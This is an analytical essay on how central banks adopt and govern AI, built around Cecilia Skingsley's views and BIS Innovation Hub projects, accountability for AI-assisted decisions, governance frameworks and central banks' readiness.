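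A decision is harder to explain if it relies on a model that nobody can explain. Central Banking listed this "black box problem" among the subjects of its interview with Skingsley. Her colleague Zhang (2025), the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, said in *Artificial intelligence and central banks* that many AI models are too opaque to use easily in decisions on monetary policy and financial stability. Zhang added that this opacity raises concerns about trust and accountability.

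Aurora offers a partial remedy because people can understand each feature its models use, such as how fast money leaves an account. But an investigator still cannot tell from the features alone why a graph neural network that combines dozens of them flagged one customer and not another. The flagged customer deserves a reason, since they may lose their bank account.

Skingsley's views on AI agents are harder to establish. She spoke with the law professor Ross Buckley at the Point Zero Forum, a conference on finance and technology that a BIS newsletter carried by Mondo Visione dated to 5–7 May 2025. The organisers' programme, Point Zero Forum's *State of Innovation in Central Banking*, listed agents among her subjects. Disruption Banking's *AI Meets Blockchain* placed the talk on the final day but reported no remark of hers about agents. Buckley predicted that AI would increasingly be "doing"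 things while a blockchain kept the record. Skingsley did say that central banks are "cautious" and not slow, but she was talking about stablecoins (private digital tokens designed to keep a steady value), not agents.

### Whether advice can become the decision

Her limit covers only the final decision on interest rates, but much of a central bank's judgment goes into the work before it. Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, asked in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Central Banker* (July 2023) which tasks a central bank can safely hand to AI and which must stay with people. He argued that senior officials need to understand how advice from AI differs from advice from human specialists. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) predicted that AI would spread "by stealth", with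 even cautious authorities giving it increasingly high-level work because it saves money and performs well.

Central banks' recent use of AI partly supports this prediction. In *Artificial intelligence and human capital*, Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues (2025) found that central banks already use AI assistants every day, but that this has not fundamentally changed how they work. They expected agents to transform that work over the next decade, under human oversight. Zhang reported that the Bank of Canada uses AI to follow economic activity, sentiment and the demand for banknotes. In all these uses, AI informs decisions that people make.

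In supervision, an AI agent that Chiu and Prenio described in 2026 can already approve a regulatory application without passing it to a supervisor. Skingsley's limit concerned interest rates, so this does not breach it. But her reason for the limit applies here too, since someone should answer for a mistaken approval.

At the next Point Zero Forum, in June 2026, regulators discussed who that should be, on a panel that included Skingsley's successor, Mancini-Griffoli. GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with three agents that work in sequence, each of them right 80% of the time. Together they are right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). This calculation assumes that their errors are independent and that nobody corrects a mistake along the way, so it is a good argument for having people check the work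 between steps as well as at the end.

Such checks take time, which a central bank may not have in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) proposed that authorities link their AI systems directly to those of private firms and create "triggered facilities", meaning support for markets that starts automatically under conditions set in advance. People would still be accountable for the rule they had written, but not for each use of it. Skingsley's point about markets where "there is nobody to call" also suggests a need for automatic responses. Her limit is easiest to keep for interest-rate decisions, where she drew it, because committees normally make them at scheduled meetings weeks apart and gain nothing from deciding in milliseconds.

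A model can shape a decision even when people formally take it. Economists' forecasts also influence rate decisions, so influence alone is no reason to exclude AI. But a governor can ask an economist why a forecast has changed and judge how well the economist defends it. A language model can also generate an explanation, though this may not describe how the model produced its answer.

A model's influence is hardest to notice when it selects or sorts the evidence. If a program like Spectrum's put a popular new product in the wrong category, the inflation estimate could be wrong before any economist saw it. The committee would then vote on that estimate and answer for the result without knowing there was any reason to question it. Staff could catch the error by checking a random sample of products by hand, as the Gaia team did with its 163 results, but they would need to do this well before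 the meeting.

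## Skills, data, governance and cooperation

Spot checks of this kind need staff who know how a program can fail and a rule about who must do the checks. Skingsley came closest to setting out such requirements in her Mauritius speech of September 2024. Mauritius's central bank was opening an innovation hub, and she offered it five lessons from running the BIS's hub.

### Lessons from running the Hub

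Skingsley advised her hosts to experiment without expecting everything to work, to take on sensitive subjects where established interests are strong, such as digital currency, to let innovation disrupt the rest of the institution, to follow a structured process, and to give the innovation team its own computer systems. This advice is for a small unit that builds prototypes, and she did not present it as a set of conditions for using AI throughout a central bank. Most of it also applies to AI, but none of the five lessons concerns data, which she had called the key ingredient of recent AI earlier in the speech.

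Skingsley knew that tolerating failure is a lot to ask of central bankers, who have a reputation for moving slowly. A failed trial is worthwhile only if others learn from it, and the Hub has a fairly good record of sharing such lessons. The Aurora and Gaia teams both published accounts of their failed attempts, so authorities building similar tools can plan for the same problems.

She recommended a structured process in which the team starts from what different users need and revises its plan as it learns more. She warned that calling a monthly meeting "sprint planning" does not make a team flexible. The failed supervisory tools that Prenio described support her point.

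Skingsley told the Mauritius audience to widen the institution's expertise to make room for disruption. The Hub's teams include data scientists, blockchain experts, economists, supervisors and lawyers. This mix is useful for AI because a data scientist can measure how often a model misreads a loan file, but a supervisor is needed to judge which errors matter.

The Hub also spreads skills by rotation. Skingsley said on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in 2023 that people, many of them on loan from central banks, typically spend two to three years at a centre and then go home. She hoped they would take a more innovative attitude back with them. However, the Hub had almost 100 staff in 2024, so only 33 to 50 would leave in a typical year. That is fewer than one for each of the 63 members, and some of those leaving are BIS employees with no central bank to return to. Rotation can give a central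 bank a few people who know how to run a trial, but it cannot train the hundreds who may use the resulting tool.

Central banks have to train their own staff. In their April 2025 bulletin on staff skills, Bell and colleagues distinguished "AI copilots", which help people do their existing work, from AI agents, which can replace people in particular tasks. For both, they recommended retraining current staff, hiring new talent and encouraging openness to innovation. The training would probably differ, though. Most employees need to know when to distrust a copilot's draft, while a smaller group has to understand a whole process well enough to notice an agent's mistakes. That group may also get less practice at the work once the agent does it.

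On the June 2026 panel that GFTN reported, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, said that human oversight means nothing if the people in charge of an AI system do not understand its data and limits or know when to challenge its output. Skingsley's demand for human accountability also depends on these skills, which she discussed only in general terms.

### Separate systems and the way back

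Jo Ann Barefoot, the podcast's host and a former US bank regulator, asked Skingsley how innovation could fit into institutions as careful as central banks. Skingsley replied that caution is a good starting point, because people's lives depend on whether the financial system works. She then suggested putting a few people in a separate IT environment, where they can bring in private vendors and "blow up things" without affecting daily work. She thought this mattered more than people first assume. In Mauritius she added that the Hub's separate systems let its teams try many technologies quickly, take more risk without endangering the BIS's core operations, and share what they learn about cloud computing with the rest of the organisation.

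An isolated environment lets a central bank experiment cautiously because it limits the damage a mistake can do. If a new program could reach payment systems or confidential bank records, the bank would have to test its security before finding out whether it was useful. In isolation, a team can try the program first and delete it if it fails. The bank then needs strict security checks only for the few tools it wants to connect to its live systems.

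But testing tools in isolation also postpones the hardest work. Gaia read public documents and Aurora used simulated payments, so neither trial showed how the tool would work with confidential records in an old database. The staff who would have to maintain a tool may first see it when the experiment ends, and its builders may already have left. In BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), a task force of central banks from the Americas warned that institutions can underestimate the effort of connecting AI tools to older systems, which can cause delays instead of raising productivity.

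When Barefoot asked how the Hub's ideas would get into existing systems, Skingsley called it "a million dollar question" and, as she usually did, left the decision to each country's authorities. That answer suits digital currency, which needs political approval, better than it suits a program that summarises inspection reports. A supervisor can usually adopt such a program without a new law, but needs a budget, a secure connection to the documents and technical support.

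Research on the Hub suggests that the difficulty is general. In *The Bank for International Settlements innovation hub*, Hodson and Milne (2026) analysed 50 Hub projects, three of them in detail (Nexus, mBridge and Genesis 1.0), and found that the projects had struggled to reach scale. They also concluded that the BIS had avoided "innovation theatre", activity that makes an institution look innovative without changing anything, and had put itself at the centre of debates about who controls financial infrastructure. In their account, the BIS took up innovation to strengthen its legitimacy and to restore public control over money and payments.

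Their finding applies only indirectly to AI, because none of the three case studies is an AI project. Nexus, for example, links countries' instant payment systems and cannot grow until several countries agree to join. A single authority can adopt an AI tool for its own use, so AI projects ought to reach daily use more easily. The supervisory surveys show that they often do not, which suggests there are obstacles inside each institution. Separate systems are probably one such obstacle, but an authority can reduce the problem by including future users and the IT department in the trial from the start.

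### From a list of risks to a governance scheme

Skingsley listed the risks of AI in a few sentences of the Mauritius speech. She said that reliance on a small number of algorithm providers could threaten financial stability, that AI could enable new kinds of cyber attack and fraud, and that it raised ethical concerns about data use, bias and fairness. She called for central banks to coordinate their response. She did not say who inside a central bank should approve an AI tool, what data it may use or what should happen after a failure.

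The task force, drawn from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, supplied much of this detail four months later. It recommended starting with internal processes that are not critical, and adapting the "three lines of defence" that many institutions already use to manage risk. For example, if a supervision department wants a language model to summarise banks' reports, the supervisors who will use it form the first line. They identify the risks, test the summaries and monitor the model for data drift, a change in the incoming material that can make the summaries worse. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set the rules and challenge the supervisors' assessment. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both.

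The task force also listed ten actions for the institution as a whole. A central bank should set up a committee with members from several disciplines, agree on principles and write a framework for applying them. It should keep an inventory of its AI tools and record who uses them and who supplies their data. Before testing begins, staff should assess the risks and the controls. Once a tool is running, they should monitor it and report incidents to the committee. The bank should also train its workforce and review the framework regularly as the technology changes.

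The advice on data is the most concrete. Before giving a model access to a database, the bank has to know how sensitive the records are, set the level of protection they need, decide which people and systems may read them, and watch for threats. It should also classify the model by the most sensitive data used to train it. Permissions matter as much as secrecy, since a carelessly configured tool that only needs to read documents could also be able to delete them. The task force also suggested searching network traffic for AI services that staff use without telling the IT department, and running tools locally so that no data leaves the building.

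The task force said it had found no entirely new way to manage AI risks and was adapting existing ones. This makes the scheme easier to adopt, but some of its rules conflict with what central banks want from AI. One rule is to use only results that people can explain, which, read strictly, could exclude the graph neural network that caught the most launderers in Aurora. Another is to treat the output of generative AI as a draft for a human expert to review. The authority whose AI agent approves regulatory applications already lets AI do more than draft. The task force did not say how much better a model would have to perform before a central bank should relax either rule.

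The scheme also does not specify which official is accountable for a mistake. Ian Phoenix of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told the June 2026 panel that the boards and senior managers of the firms it regulates remain responsible however much freedom they give an AI agent. A central bank could apply the same rule to itself, which would fit Skingsley's insistence on human accountability.

Good internal rules do little about her first risk. According to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), a survey between October 2025 and January 2026 found that 69% of all respondents, and 76% of those in industry, relied on OpenAI. Even if each institution chose the company carefully, a long failure there would affect most of them at once. Central banks cannot easily create an alternative. Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Artificial intelligence,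 growth and financial stability*, explained that high fixed costs and economies of scale favour a few very large AI firms. He suggested that smaller economies adapt models to local needs and languages instead of duplicating those costs.

### What a community of central banks can share

Skingsley proposed that central banks form "a community of practice to share knowledge, data, best practices and AI tools". Some of these are easier to share than others. She wanted AI in "the public square" instead of in "walled gardens" that benefit only a few.

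Knowledge and practices are the easiest to share, because a central bank can explain how it tested a model without revealing anything about the banks it supervises. The task force's report came from this kind of cooperation. The Hub already serves a network of more than 200 central bank experts on innovation, according to National Technology News' *Tommaso Mancini-Griffoli to head up BIS Innovation Hub*.

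Tools are harder to share. The 19 institutions in the Ellipse community can all use the same code, but each has to connect it to its own databases, apply its own reporting rules and often work in its own language. A private supplier may also control a shared tool's most important component, as with Gaia, which sent its pages to GPT-4.

Data is the most difficult to share. Confidentiality laws cover the internal bank documents that supervisors hold, and privacy law protects the personal information in payment records. A central bank may be willing to share this material but have no legal right to. Aurora's method, which shares what models have learned instead of the payments themselves, is a partial solution. It works when everyone is looking for the same pattern in similar records, but it would be less useful for supervisors' written judgments, which differ in form and meaning between countries.

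National interest can stop cooperation even where the law allows it. A government may not want foreign officials to see a weakness in its payment system, or may not want its records stored on servers abroad. SUERF's *Implementation and governance of artificial intelligence in central banks* lists sovereignty, performance and security among the trade-offs of cloud services. Skingsley acknowledged on the podcast that international collaboration is hard, though she thought central banks had more in common than divided them.

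### How ready central banks are

The Irving Fisher Committee, a BIS-hosted group that works on central bank statistics, surveyed central banks about AI in late 2024. The survey covered 60 jurisdictions, according to slides from the BIS (2026). The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* reports that 33% of central banks were discussing AI for internal use extensively, 62% moderately and only 5% not at all. SUERF's brief on the same survey describes interest as high and adoption as still low.

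Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning* (2026) reports that AI was a key strategic goal at 50% of 44 central banks in 2026, up from 30.8% a year earlier. The earlier figure cannot be a share of 44 banks (13 would be 29.5% and 14 would be 31.8%), so a different group must have answered in 2025, which may explain some of the increase. Data, a requirement that Skingsley's five lessons left out, was a key goal at 79.5% of the banks in 2026.

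In a 2026 overview of generative AI in central banks, the BIS identified data quality and IT infrastructure as the main practical difficulties. *AI readiness in central banks*, a BIS report by Cova (28 October 2026), links the growing interest in AI to its potential to support a wide range of central banks' activities. But a central bank can see that potential and make AI a goal long before its records are in a form that a model can use.

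OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) concluded from working-group discussions that central banks differ more in capability than in enthusiasm. Some have their own data scientists and secure systems, while others have small teams, little money and slow approval procedures. "We lag, but we cannot lag forever," one participant said. At the launch of the survey that The Star covered, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to make AI part of their work. Shared tools would help these institutions most, but they have the fewest people to install and check such tools.

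Asian central banks seem to worry more about information security than about talent shortages. SEACEN, a regional training and research centre, surveyed 33 institutions for *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) and received answers from 13 of its 19 full members. In its separately published figures on perceived risks, 95% of institutions named information security, 84% dependence on outside companies, 79% models that are hard to understand and 53% talent shortages. Skingsley's list includes the first two risks but not the opacity of models, which bears directly on whether officials can explain a decision.

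### The position since Skingsley left

The BIS (2025) gave Mancini-Griffoli the same broad task as Skingsley, to foster collaboration among central banks on financial technology, so it has kept the Hub's cooperative purpose. His appointment does not show whether he shares Skingsley's view that central banks must use AI to understand it. He joined the June 2026 panel on AI agents, but GFTN's account of it covers only what other speakers said.

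In his speech in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, Hernández de Cos, the general manager of the BIS, spoke mostly about AI's effects on growth, jobs, trade and financial stability, and hardly at all about central banks' own use of AI. He said that AI leaves their mandate unchanged but makes the economy harder to read, which makes good measurement, judgment and international cooperation more valuable. This develops the half of Skingsley's argument about observing AI's effects. It is compatible with the other half, that central banks should use AI themselves, but does not require them to adopt AI tools.

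He also took two of her concerns further. He explained that AI may favour cyber attackers, because they need to find only one weakness while defenders have to protect the whole system. Skingsley had also warned about dependence on a few providers, and he added that the AI industry's investment boom relies increasingly on debt. If returns disappoint, investment could collapse and the damage could spread through the economy. A central bank that depends on one of these firms could then lose a supplier during the crisis it was trying to manage.

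Aino Bunge, a deputy governor of the Riksbank, is closest to Skingsley's original position. At the BIS Innovation Summit in September 2025, she said that "standing by and watching is not an option", because central banks that fail to keep up cannot manage the risks either (*Bunge*, 2025). Like Skingsley, she wanted central banks to share best practices through the BIS, but she was more worried about whether countries would cooperate. She said that geopolitical tensions were making it harder to manage cross-border risks, and that some now treated lighter regulation as a competitive advantage, even in areas important for stability.
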